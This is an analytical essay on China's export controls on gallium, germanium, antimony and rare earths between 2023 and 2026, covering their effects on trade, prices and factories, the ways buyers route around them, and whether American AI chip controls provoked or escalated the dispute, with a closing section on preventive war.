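The US mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, second only to China's 270,000 (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths*). But its main mine, at Mountain Pass in California, yields mostly light rare earths. Separating rare earths from each other is also the difficult part of production, because they are so chemically similar that a plant must repeat the same extraction many times. Several American companies made small quantities of heavy rare earths in 2025, but none produced them steadily on a commercial scale (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*).

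China protected this advantage in 2023 by banning exports of its rare-earth processing technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*.

### Four measures, from paperwork to foreign factories

China's first measure required only paperwork. On 3 July 2023, nine months after the American chip controls, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the customs service announced that nobody could export gallium or germanium without permission from 1 August. The order, MOFCOM's *关于对镓、锗相关物项实施出口管制的公告* (2023), covered every destination. Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023) counted 14 controlled items, including wafers and scrap as well as raw metal. It also set out what an exporter has to do:

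- register with the ministry as an exporter of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses;
- send the provincial commerce department the sales contract, a technical description of the goods and the identity documents of the staff responsible;
- name the importer and the final user, and supply a certificate of what that user will do with the material.

The province then passes the file to the ministry, which decides. Deloitte expected this to take about two months. Mondaq's *China releases latest export control measures on gallium and germanium* warned of 60 working days (nearly three months) or more.

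The second measure was a ban aimed only at the US. MOFCOM issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) on 3 December 2024, the day after a new round of American chip controls. The first clause forbids the export of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. The second forbids, "in principle", sales to the US of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, and orders stricter checks on graphite. The words "in principle" leave officials free to make exceptions. The notice also makes anyone in any country legally liable for passing such Chinese goods on to an American buyer.

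China suspended the second clause in November 2025 as part of the Busan truce and later extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). But the military ban remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and the older licensing system still applies. An American company can buy gallium again if the ministry approves the sale and the metal isn't for the armed forces.

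The third measure did the most damage. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025) covers metals, alloys, oxides and compounds, as well as magnets that contain samarium-cobalt, terbium or dysprosium. It does not cover neodymium magnets without those additions. The rules took effect the same day, whereas exporters had a month to prepare in 2023.

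An exporter must obtain a licence and write the control number of each item on the customs declaration. If customs officers doubt the declaration, they hold the goods until they have an answer. SMM's *General Administration of Customs Issues Announcement on Querying Suspected Controlled Goods* (2025) reports that from June they also questioned shipments that came without a licence but looked as if they might need one. The exporter then had seven working days to submit contracts and technical reports, so even a magnet that is not on the control list can be delayed.

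The fourth measure, on 9 October 2025, extended Chinese law to companies abroad, much as the US had done with foreign-made chips. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required a foreign company to get a Chinese licence before exporting certain goods from one foreign country to another. It covered three kinds of goods:

- foreign-made magnets, sputtering targets (the slabs from which chipmakers deposit thin metal films) and parts containing such magnets, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value;
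- listed rare-earth items made abroad from Chinese material with Chinese rare-earth technology;
- listed items that came from China in the first place.

The 0.1% threshold is so low that a $200 motor part would reach it with 20 cents' worth of controlled material, which is less than a gram of dysprosium oxide at the 2025 average Chinese price of $239 a kilogram. The usual American threshold for controlled US content in foreign goods is 25%. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* still describes the Chinese rules in American legal terms, as a "de minimis" rule and a "foreign direct product" rule, because they work in the same way as the American ones.

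The ministry would in principle refuse licences for military users, companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by such a company. It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips of 256 layers or more, or the machines and materials for either, and on goods for research on AI with potential military uses. Unlike the three earlier measures, the rule explicitly mentions chips and AI. But according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), the ministry said it acted because foreigners had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users abroad.

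Each seller would also have had to give the next buyer a declaration stating the share of Chinese rare earths in the goods and the buyer's duty to seek a licence. A Korean firm selling a component to a Dutch machine builder, for example, would have had to tell the builder to apply to Beijing before shipping the machine to Taiwan. China suspended the notice on 7 November, before the rules for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 61* (2025). The April licensing stayed in place, although the ministry began to give selected exporters general licences, so they no longer had to apply for each sale separately.

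### What happened to trade and prices

Buyers reacted before the first controls started. China exported 7.58 tonnes of gallium products in July 2023, nearly five times as much as in June, and then none in August, according to customs figures in the state newspaper Global Times. Germanium exports also stopped in August. Xinhua's *China approves certain export applications for gallium, germanium* (2023) reports that the ministry announced its first approvals in late September.

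The two-month gap did little harm by itself, but germanium exports never recovered. In the first nine months of the year, China exported 36,656 kilograms of the metal in 2023, 18,787 in 2024 and 7,520 in 2025 (Tolcin, *Germanium*, 2026). The rush of July 2023 inflates the first figure somewhat, but exports had still roughly halved before China banned sales to the US, so ordinary licensing was enough to cut total exports sharply. Suspending the ban did not quickly reverse the decline. In December 2025, a month after the suspension, exports of wrought germanium were 69% lower than a year earlier (Asian Metal, *Monthly Germanium Market Report Feb 2026*, 2026).

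Prices rose sharply for some of the metals. Germanium averaged $1,392 a kilogram in Europe in 2023 and about $4,100 in 2025. Antimony rose from $5.49 a pound to $25 over the same period, peaking at $27.50 in June 2025 before falling to $20.30 by November. Gallium rose less. Its price in China went from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). The average value of American gallium imports rose from $365 a kilogram in 2023 to about $580 in 2025.

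Rare earths cost more outside China than inside it. Dysprosium oxide was slightly cheaper in China in 2025 than in 2024, because export licensing kept material in the country. In Europe, its price roughly tripled within a month of the April controls, to about $850 a kilogram, according to the price-reporting firm Argus. This gap gives manufacturers a reason to move to China, where they can buy the material at the lower price without an export licence.

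Despite the ban, American imports of several of the restricted materials rose in 2025. Imports of germanium metal fell by two thirds, to 7,000 kilograms, but imports of germanium dioxide rose by 55%, which Tolcin attributes to buyers hurrying to beat possible tariffs on Canada. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms, although the ban was in force for almost the whole year. Antimony oxide imports rose from 24,000 to 39,000 tonnes.

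### The factory stoppages of 2025

The licensing of rare earth exports that China introduced in April 2025 stopped factories. Chinese magnet exports fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May, about three quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago Explorer plant for a week that month because it was short of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. European parts makers also shut some production lines. By August, Chinese magnet exports were higher than a year earlier.

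The legal text had hardly changed in those months, but the ministry had begun to approve more applications. Foreign carmakers' output therefore depended on how fast the ministry processed them. A government can slow or speed up that process without announcing anything.

The April rules probably hurt more than the 2024 ban because they applied to every country. When a ban covers only one country, companies there can still buy from another. Under the April rules, Japanese, German and Korean buyers were waiting for licences too, so there was hardly anyone to buy from. The magnets are also made to fit a particular motor, and a car can't leave the factory without its steering motor, even if the missing magnet is cheap.

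Some American manufacturers reported "acute" shortages of critical minerals, especially germanium, in an April 2025 survey cited by S&P Global. These reports show that particular firms had difficulty, but no published count of lost output covers all four measures.

### What a complete cut-off would cost

USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) is the best attempt to quantify the damage, though it predates the ban. It estimated what would happen if China exported no gallium or germanium to any country for a year.

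The model works in two steps. The first finds the new price and quantity outside China. For gallium it takes away China's net exports, 159 tonnes in 2022, and lets stocks and spare plants elsewhere make up part of the loss. The quantity left to the rest of the world falls by 39.5%. The price must then rise until buyers want no more than the 60.5% that remains. How far that is depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases for each 1% change in price. USGS estimated it at −0.53 for gallium, so the ratio of the new price *P′* to the old price *P* must satisfy

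(*P′*/*P*)^−0.53 = 0.605

which gives a price about 2.6 times as high. For germanium, other countries have more stocks and more production, so the quantity falls by only 5.5% and the price rises by 26%.

In the second step, the model assumes that American supply shrinks in the same proportion. It then uses tables of what 405 American industries buy from one another to calculate the pattern of output closest to the old one that the remaining metal can support.

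| Chinese exports cut off | Fall in US economic output | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The gallium loss equals about 0.013% of the American economy in 2021 and is more than twenty times the roughly $135 million the US paid for imports of gallium metal and gallium arsenide wafers in 2025. Over 90% of the loss comes from products that companies can't make because they lack the metal, and hardly any comes from the higher price. Almost half of the loss falls on the semiconductor industry.

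The model assumes that customers cannot switch between rival products, such as wireless links and fibre cables, which raises the estimated loss. It also treats all forms of a metal as interchangeable, which lowers the estimate, since a lens maker needs crystals and cannot use powder. Finished devices that foreign factories could no longer supply are left out. A dollar figure is also a poor guide to military harm, because a radar that no one can build is counted only at its price.

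Events have since tested parts of the model, though never its exact scenario. Gallium's price rose much less than the predicted 2.6-fold, as expected given that the metal kept reaching the US through other countries. Germanium's price nearly tripled even though exports never stopped completely, whereas the model predicted a rise of about a quarter from a total cut-off. This is most likely because germanium supplies have been restricted for more than two years, while USGS assumed that stocks could make up for a loss of as much as 58% of China's exports over one year. For germanium at least, the published loss is probably too low for a long dispute. The model doesn't cover rare earths.

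### Ways around the restrictions

The fastest way around a ban is to buy through a third country, which takes weeks or months. The US uses about 19 tonnes of gallium a year, roughly 2% of what China produces, so diverting a small share of Chinese output can meet all US demand. Canada and Germany provided 44% of American gallium metal imports from 2021 to 2024, although neither produces primary gallium. They refine or recycle metal that very often came from China. Reuters found a similar pattern in antimony, with unusually large amounts of antimony oxide reaching the US from Thailand and Mexico in the five months after the ban. The 2024 notice forbids such resale, but to enforce it Chinese officials would have to trace metal that looks the same wherever it comes from. Buyers who reroute also pay a middleman's margin, and rerouting fails when China limits sales to the middlemen too.

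Stockpiles can replace lost imports immediately, but only until they run out. American gallium users held 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, about nine weeks' supply. The Pentagon had a reserve of germanium but none of gallium, according to United Nations University's *China has banned US exports of key minerals for computer chips*. The licensing rules also make it hard to build up stocks, because the exporter must name a final user and a trader buying metal to store doesn't have one.

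Recycling offers limited help. Gallium users already reprocess the scrap from making wafers, but nobody in the US recovers gallium from old devices. Recycled antimony, mostly from car batteries, met 12% of American demand in 2025. Recyclers can recover germanium from old military lenses, but only as fast as the armed forces retire them. Substitutes also take time. Safety approval for a new flame retardant for cables takes at least six months, according to a distributor quoted by Fastmarkets.

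New production is the lasting solution, but it takes years. By the end of 2025, companies had announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the Pentagon had put $29.9 million into a demonstration plant in Louisiana. The Pentagon also lent $150 million for a heavy rare-earth separation plant at Mountain Pass. In October 2025, a company broke ground on an antimony mine in Idaho. The owner of a zinc smelter in Tennessee has considered a $150 million project that it believes could meet up to 80% of American demand for both gallium and germanium.

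These sums are small for governments that spend billions on chip plants. Schnebele estimates that idle plants outside China, Japan and Russia could make 100 tonnes of gallium a year, five times what the US uses. But these plants can't count on a lasting price, because China has about 700 tonnes of unused annual capacity and could flood the market, bankrupting a new producer soon after it opened. For that reason, few private investors will build without a government guarantee.

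### The dispute that began in 2010

In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim, Japanese traders reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. Beijing denied imposing an embargo, and some scholars doubt there was an organised one because Japanese import records show no uniform fall. But China had already cut its rare-earth export quotas for all buyers by about 40% that summer. Some rare-earth prices rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011, then fell most of the way back as buyers found ways to use less.

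The US, the European Union and Japan challenged the quotas and export taxes at the World Trade Organization in March 2012. China argued that it was conserving a scarce resource. The judges rejected this argument in 2014 because they found that the quotas favoured Chinese manufacturers over foreign ones. The ruling led China to abolish the quotas and taxes in 2015, nearly five years after the crisis.

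A similar case today would be harder to win. China now justifies its controls on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, which fall under a separate and much looser exception in trade law. The US relies on the same exception for its chip controls. The WTO's appeals court has also had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, because the US blocked new appointments.

Investment after 2010 had mixed results. Japan's government and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian miner that was building a refinery in Malaysia, in return for long-term supply. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. The American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine without such a backer and went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. Lynas survived largely because it had a patient lender and a guaranteed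 customer.

China's share of rare-earth mining has fallen from around 97% in 2010 to 69%, but the change came much later for heavy rare earths. Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, almost 15 years after the trawler incident and a month after China began requiring licences to export it.

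## Whether AI controls caused the retaliation, and whether it escalated

China's mineral controls have stopped factories and raised prices, and critics of the AI race count them among its harms. That is fair only if American AI controls provoked them, and several came right after tariffs instead. It also matters whether China's responses grew. Retaliation is a measure one state takes in response to another's, and it may end there. In escalation, each response is broader or more dangerous than the step before it. A government can accept retaliation as a known consequence of its policy, but it can't know in advance how much harm escalation will do, because that depends on steps neither side has chosen yet.

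### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In the 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two opposite accounts of how states respond to pressure.

In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. One takes a step it considers defensive, and the other sees a threat and responds in kind. The first state knows it meant no harm and assumes the other knows this too, so it reads the response as proof of hostility and goes further. The remedy in this model is reassurance, because pressure provokes more pressure. The usual example is the lead-up to the First World War.

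In the deterrence model, one state wants to gain at the other's expense and looks for signs of weakness. A concession leads it to expect another and press for it, so the way to keep the peace is to stand firm. The usual example is the appeasement of Hitler. According to Jervis, the model that fits a conflict depends on what the other state wants, which governments often misjudge.

The spiral model predicts that China will retaliate each time the US tightens chip controls, that its retaliation will grow, and that it will ease off when the US does. The deterrence model predicts that China will apply pressure after the US makes concessions and ease off when the US holds firm. Chinese officials can also reason this way about the US, expecting that if they quietly accept one chip control, another will follow. China would then be retaliating to deter further controls, but to the US this would look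 much like a spiral.

Timing alone can't show what caused a Chinese measure, because the US has acted against Chinese companies so often since 2022 that almost any Chinese step comes within weeks of an American one. China's official notices don't help much either, because they nearly always cite national security. Chinese spokespeople's complaints from the same days are usually more specific, and the choice of target can also hint at the cause.

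| US move | Chinese move | Gap | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: chip controls | 3 July 2023: licensing of gallium and germanium | 9 months | Chip controls, including those of US allies |
| 17 October 2023: tighter chip controls | 20 October 2023: licensing of graphite | 3 days | Chip controls |
| 2 December 2024: more chip controls | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 1 day | Chip controls |
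| 4 February 2025: 10% tariff | 4 February 2025: licensing of tungsten and four other metals | Same day | Tariffs |
| 2 April 2025: sweeping tariffs | 4 April 2025: licensing of seven rare earths | 2 days | Tariffs |
| 29 September 2025: rule on subsidiaries of listed firms | 9 October 2025: controls reaching foreign factories | 10 days | Several US measures and a coming summit |
| 8 June 2026: longer list of Chinese military companies | 22 June 2026: export controls on 10 US firms | 14 days | The list |
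| 16 November 2026: limits on overseas data centres | None by the start of December | | |

### Chip controls and the first mineral controls

China first responded to the October 2022 controls by filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, the American memory maker. It turned to minerals in July, when it announced licensing for exports of gallium and germanium. This was nine months after the American rule but three days after the Netherlands published limits Washington had sought on exports of chipmaking machines. It was also three days before the US Treasury secretary arrived in Beijing for talks.

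The Chinese government said that the licensing protected national security and did not target any country. But Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told China Daily that it was "just a start" and that tougher technology restrictions would bring tougher countermeasures. Chip controls therefore probably triggered the licensing, although the Dutch controls were closer to it in time than the American ones.

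The same pattern recurred in October 2023, when China announced export licensing for graphite three days after the United States tightened its chip rules. Graphite goes mainly into batteries, so China seems to have chosen it because other countries depended on Chinese supply rather than for any connection with chips. But China's ban on exporting rare-earth processing technology in December 2023 and its licensing of antimony exports in August 2024 had no obvious American trigger, so it was apparently also building export controls on its own timetable.

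The clearest case of AI controls causing retaliation came in December 2024. On 2 December, Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, but only to the US, and a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls. Two of the three metals are important to the chip industry. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a translated Voice of America report, notes that observers widely saw the ban as a response to the chip restrictions.

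Even so, Beijing had prepared for this with new regulations on dual-use exports, which came into force on 1 December, a day before the American announcement. The chip controls explain the ban's date and target better than they explain why China had the legal means to impose it.

### Tariffs and rare earths

In 2025, tariffs became the trigger for China's retaliation. On 4 February, when a new 10% American tariff took effect, China began licensing exports of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced much larger tariffs, it introduced the rare-earth licensing that later stopped car factories. That day it also announced a 34% tariff to match the new American one, export controls on 16 American companies, and restrictions on 11 more under its "unreliable entity list", a blacklist of foreign firms. The US halted sales of Nvidia's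 H20 chip to China only later that month, so the halt can't have caused these measures.

The Chinese measure that did the most damage was a response to tariffs, which seriously weakens the argument that the AI race provoked China's retaliation. Critics of the race would be partly right to reply that the earlier fight over chips gave China the means to retaliate and practice in doing so. But China was already cutting its rare-earth export quotas in 2010, the year of its dispute with Japan over a fishing boat, for reasons unrelated to advanced chips.

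Chip controls did help prolong the crisis. US tariffs climbed to 145% and Chinese tariffs to 125% before the two governments agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut them for 90 days. The next day, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American law, and later in May it stopped sales of chip-design software to China. On 2 June the Chinese ministry cited both steps as violations of the Geneva agreement. Washington accused China of holding back magnets. After further talks in London, the US allowed software sales again in early July and H20 sales soon afterwards. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the H20 decision was part of the deal on magnets.

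China had withheld magnets, and the US had loosened its chip controls. According to the deterrence model, this should have encouraged Beijing to try the same tactic on a larger scale, which it did three months later.

### The October 2025 crisis

On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. This Affiliates Rule immediately restricted thousands of Chinese firms. China responded on 9 October with six notices, one of which extended its rare-earth licensing to factories abroad.

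In the notices themselves, Beijing gave national security and military use abroad as its reasons. On 12 October, however, the ministry complained that Washington had introduced a string of restrictions in the little more than 20 days since talks in Madrid, and mentioned the Affiliates Rule and new fees on Chinese ships in American ports.

The timing suggests a third motive, which was to gain leverage for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping due at the end of the month. China issued its notices ten days after the Affiliates Rule, and eight of those days were a public holiday in China. Officials could hardly have drafted such elaborate rules in that time, so they had probably prepared them earlier and were waiting for an occasion to issue them. Baskaran (2025), in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, observed that the controls strengthened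 China's position for the meeting. The American rule probably explains when China acted, and the coming summit may help explain why it went so far.

It is also debatable whether the Affiliates Rule was an AI control. Huawei and several Chinese chipmakers were on the Entity List, and the rule extended the restrictions to their subsidiaries. But it applied to listed companies in every industry and to every kind of controlled product. Washington would have had reasons to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries even if AI had never become a strategic issue.

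By this point the sequence meets the definition of escalation. China had gone from requiring paperwork for two metals to banning exports to one country, then to worldwide licensing that stopped factories, and then to rules for goods made abroad. The US had gone from restricting particular chips to restricting thousands of companies, and had added tariffs. On 10 October Trump threatened a further 100% tariff and controls on "any and all critical software" from the start of November. But all these steps were economic, and neither government moved military forces as part of the exchange.

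### The Busan truce

The sequence stopped when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to pause most of their newest measures for a year. The US suspended the Affiliates Rule and the port fees, halved a 20% tariff related to fentanyl, and kept other tariff increases on hold. China suspended the six October notices, the December 2024 ban, and various tariffs and restrictions on companies, and promised to buy American soybeans.

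The truce left the older measures in force, including the American chip controls of 2022 to 2024 and China's licensing of the first seven rare earths. Most of the measures it covered were suspended for a fixed period, not repealed.

Either model can explain Busan. Two frightened governments may have seen that they were escalating and reassured each other, as the spiral model suggests, or Chinese pressure may have worked, as the deterrence model suggests. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) favors the deterrence explanation, reporting that the mineral controls "helped pressure Washington to back down". Less than six weeks after Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. China's response is a useful test of whether concessions invite pressure. If they do, the months after the H200 decision should show new Chinese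 demands without new American provocations.

AI controls mostly did not cause China's retaliation in 2026. China tied each of its main measures to a particular American step, and none of those steps was a new AI chip control. On 8 June the US added companies to its list of those it says work with the Chinese military. Two weeks later China restricted exports to ten American firms, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* judged the effect on magnet exports to be largely symbolic, but expected higher costs for American companies trying to build their own supply chain. China also barred 46 American firms from government procurement (Seth 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*).

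*China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* (Xu, 2026) reports that Beijing condemned new American tariffs in July but didn't retaliate. On 5 August, Beijing retaliated against restrictions that the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, had placed on Chinese drones, routers, undersea cables and testing laboratories. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) lists the response: case-by-case review of drone exports to the US, a ban on dealings with six American organisations, a security review of imported printers, and an end to some factory inspections by American certifiers. The ministry called this "overall restrained".

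In these exchanges, China retaliated but did not escalate. Each response was far narrower than the October 2025 controls, and none disturbed the truce. American concessions on chips did not stop Chinese retaliation entirely, but there is little sign that they encouraged China to apply new pressure.

### The November 2026 chip rule

In September 2026, as Xi arrived for a state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to extend the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were looking for "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Both sides formally extended the truce in early November. A week later, Washington announced its largest new technology control since Trump returned to office.

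The rule has three main parts, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains:

- A data centre anywhere outside the US that uses advanced American chips needs a licence if it provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China.
- Exporters need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned.
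- Chip plants outside China have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a little-known designer is too weak to need a licence.

The first part matters most, because it restricts the renting of chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by The Straits Times, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. The rule therefore threatened to take away more compute than most earlier controls had. It was also clearly about AI, unlike the tariffs and the Affiliates Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to refer to ordinary AI chips and servers. It states that the rule's purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing limits, and it doesn't mention a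 race.

The timing of the remote access rule seems to have a domestic explanation, although it looks like a deliberate provocation. The government filed the rule on 16 November, Trump landed in Shenzhen on the 18th, and the rule took effect on the 19th, the day he and Xi held their talks. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on 12 November that the rule could help the department answer its critics. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia, which had raised questions about how American chips were reaching Chinese customers. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule in the Commerce Department's place, a move Rhodium Group calls "Bessent's Commerce coup".

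### Beijing's threat and its extension of the truce

China's Ministry of Commerce objected at once. On 17 November it said that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and that China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry complained about export controls and interference in trade with third countries, not about American talk of winning a race.

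Beijing could have carried out the threat simply by letting the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. The ban would have returned without a new announcement. Instead, the ministry extended the suspension on 24 November. Around the same time, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

The Straits Times collected three explanations for China's restraint from people who follow Chinese policy. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Ministry of Commerce, described it as patience, saying that American agencies have "different practices", that China was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted, and that China's response would depend on how much Chinese companies suffered. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought that Trump had reassured Beijing by publicly backing the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who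 had left during the scandal and favours selling chips to China. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, while retaining "a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further".

Wilder's explanation accounts least well for the decision itself, because Wilder also thought that China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return. The return could then explain only why the announcement came a few days early. Zhou and Zhao largely agree, and the form of the decision supports them. A two-month extension, after an earlier one of a year, keeps the threat close. Xi also has his own reasons to want calm, since he is expected to seek a fourth term at the 2027 party congress.

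The events of November don't fit a simple spiral of escalation. The US imposed a large AI control at an awkward moment, and China kept its side of the truce. It may have done so partly because it did not see the rule as the settled policy of a united government. Jervis observed that states tend to think a rival's actions are more centrally planned than they are, but Beijing seems to have avoided that mistake here. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Chinese officials blamed the rule on divisions within the administration, and so had an incentive to protect their relationship with Trump.

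It is too early to conclude from November that China backs down when Washington tightens controls, though supporters of firm controls can also cite it as evidence. The rule was less than a week old when China extended the suspension, and its effect depends on enforcement that had barely begun. China also had reason to wait, because it still stood to gain from the truce, including through lower tariffs.

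### When the truce ends

Official notices show that most of the truce ends on 10 January 2027, though accounts differ on this because its parts have different end dates. The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends that day, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), citing the ministry's text, reports the same end date for China's suspension of the six October 2025 notices. Only the suspension of the December 2024 ban and its stricter checks on graphite continues until 27 January. The Shenzhen summit did not produce a longer extension, as the historian Chris Miller noted in The Straits Times' *The chip war's next battleground* (2026).

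The newest disagreement is about tariffs. On 25 November Washington proposed additional tariffs on 14 economies that it accuses of producing more than the market needs, with a rate of 20% for China. The next day the Chinese ministry reserved the right to respond. But it noted that Washington had exempted the goods covered by a $30 billion tariff-cutting arrangement the two countries had reached in September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026). By the start of December China appeared to have taken no countermeasure against either the chip rule or the proposed tariffs. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Florida.

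### Whether mutual dependence restrains the two sides

Some attribute the calm since Busan to mutual dependence. In 2025 each government learned how much the other could hurt it by withholding chips or rare earths, and both stopped escalating within three weeks of the October crisis. China's restraint after the November rule and American hesitation both fit this view. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls. If so, China's mineral controls act much like a deterrent, and US chip controls may do the same.

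Others think that each round leaves both sides with more controls to use in the next. When the two sides paused their dispute in 2025, China kept the licensing system it had introduced that April and could quickly bring back the October notices. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) makes this point about the latest extension. In August, Beijing was also moving towards closer oversight of the whole supply chain for critical minerals, according to China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026). The US has kept the Affiliates Rule in reserve and has now added limits on overseas data centres.

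The two views are compatible, since a government with more ways to hurt its rival can also deter it better. The two governments' behaviour so far supports the first view, as no measure since Busan has come close to those of October 2025. But both could now do more damage, and do it faster, than in 2022, which supports the second.

This restraint is less stable than it looks, partly because both governments suspended their measures instead of repealing them. The Affiliates Rule and the six Chinese notices will return on 10 January unless officials act, so a missed deadline or a quarrel inside either government could restart the escalation without anyone deciding to.

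Each side is also trying to end its dependence on the other, the US by paying for mines and refineries and China by making its own chips. Whichever succeeds first will have less to fear from the other and less reason to hold back. This will probably take years, given how far Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's and how long Lynas needed to produce heavy rare earths.

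## Fear of permanent disadvantage as a cause of war

The dispute over chips and minerals has stayed economic, partly because each government fears what the other could still do to it. A war would harm both countries far more than any trade measure, so either government would need a much stronger motive to start one. Critics think framing AI as a decisive race provides that motive, because a government that expects to be at its rival's mercy within a few years may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance of winning.

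### The security dilemma and preventive war

The spiral model is based on the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safe makes another less safe. In a 1978 article, Jervis added that some of these dilemmas are much worse than others, depending on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Two peaceful neighbours can both become safer by building fortresses, but if they can build only tanks, neither can be sure that the other's tanks are meant for defence.

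A data centre can answer customers' questions or look for weaknesses in a rival's power grid, and outsiders can't easily see which it is doing. The political scientist Sarah Kreps writes in the Perry World House collection that rivals can count missiles but have no comparable way to measure progress in AI. Experts disagree about whether AI favours attack. Rendall and colleagues note the worry that it could help attackers invent biological weapons. Fearon guesses that on the battlefield it will favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground and will face better surveillance and more accurate fire.

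Security dilemmas usually lead to larger arsenals rather than war. Preventive war is the extreme case, in which a state starts a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Pre-emption is striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" for both, but bombing a data centre to stop a rival from building superintelligence would be preventive.

Governments that feared a rising rival have sometimes attacked and sometimes held back. In 1914, German generals feared that Russia's growing army and railways would within a few years make it too strong to beat. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. But in the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

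### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should do better by settling on terms close to the war's expected outcome than by fighting. In 1995 Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to settle. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state knows this, so it may fight now even though both states would prefer an enforceable deal.

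Robert Powell showed in 2006 that this problem underlies several explanations of war that had seemed unrelated. War becomes likely when a large, rapid shift in power is coming. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make concessions along the way to make up for each of the declining state's small losses, and the declining state never faces a single moment after which it is helpless.

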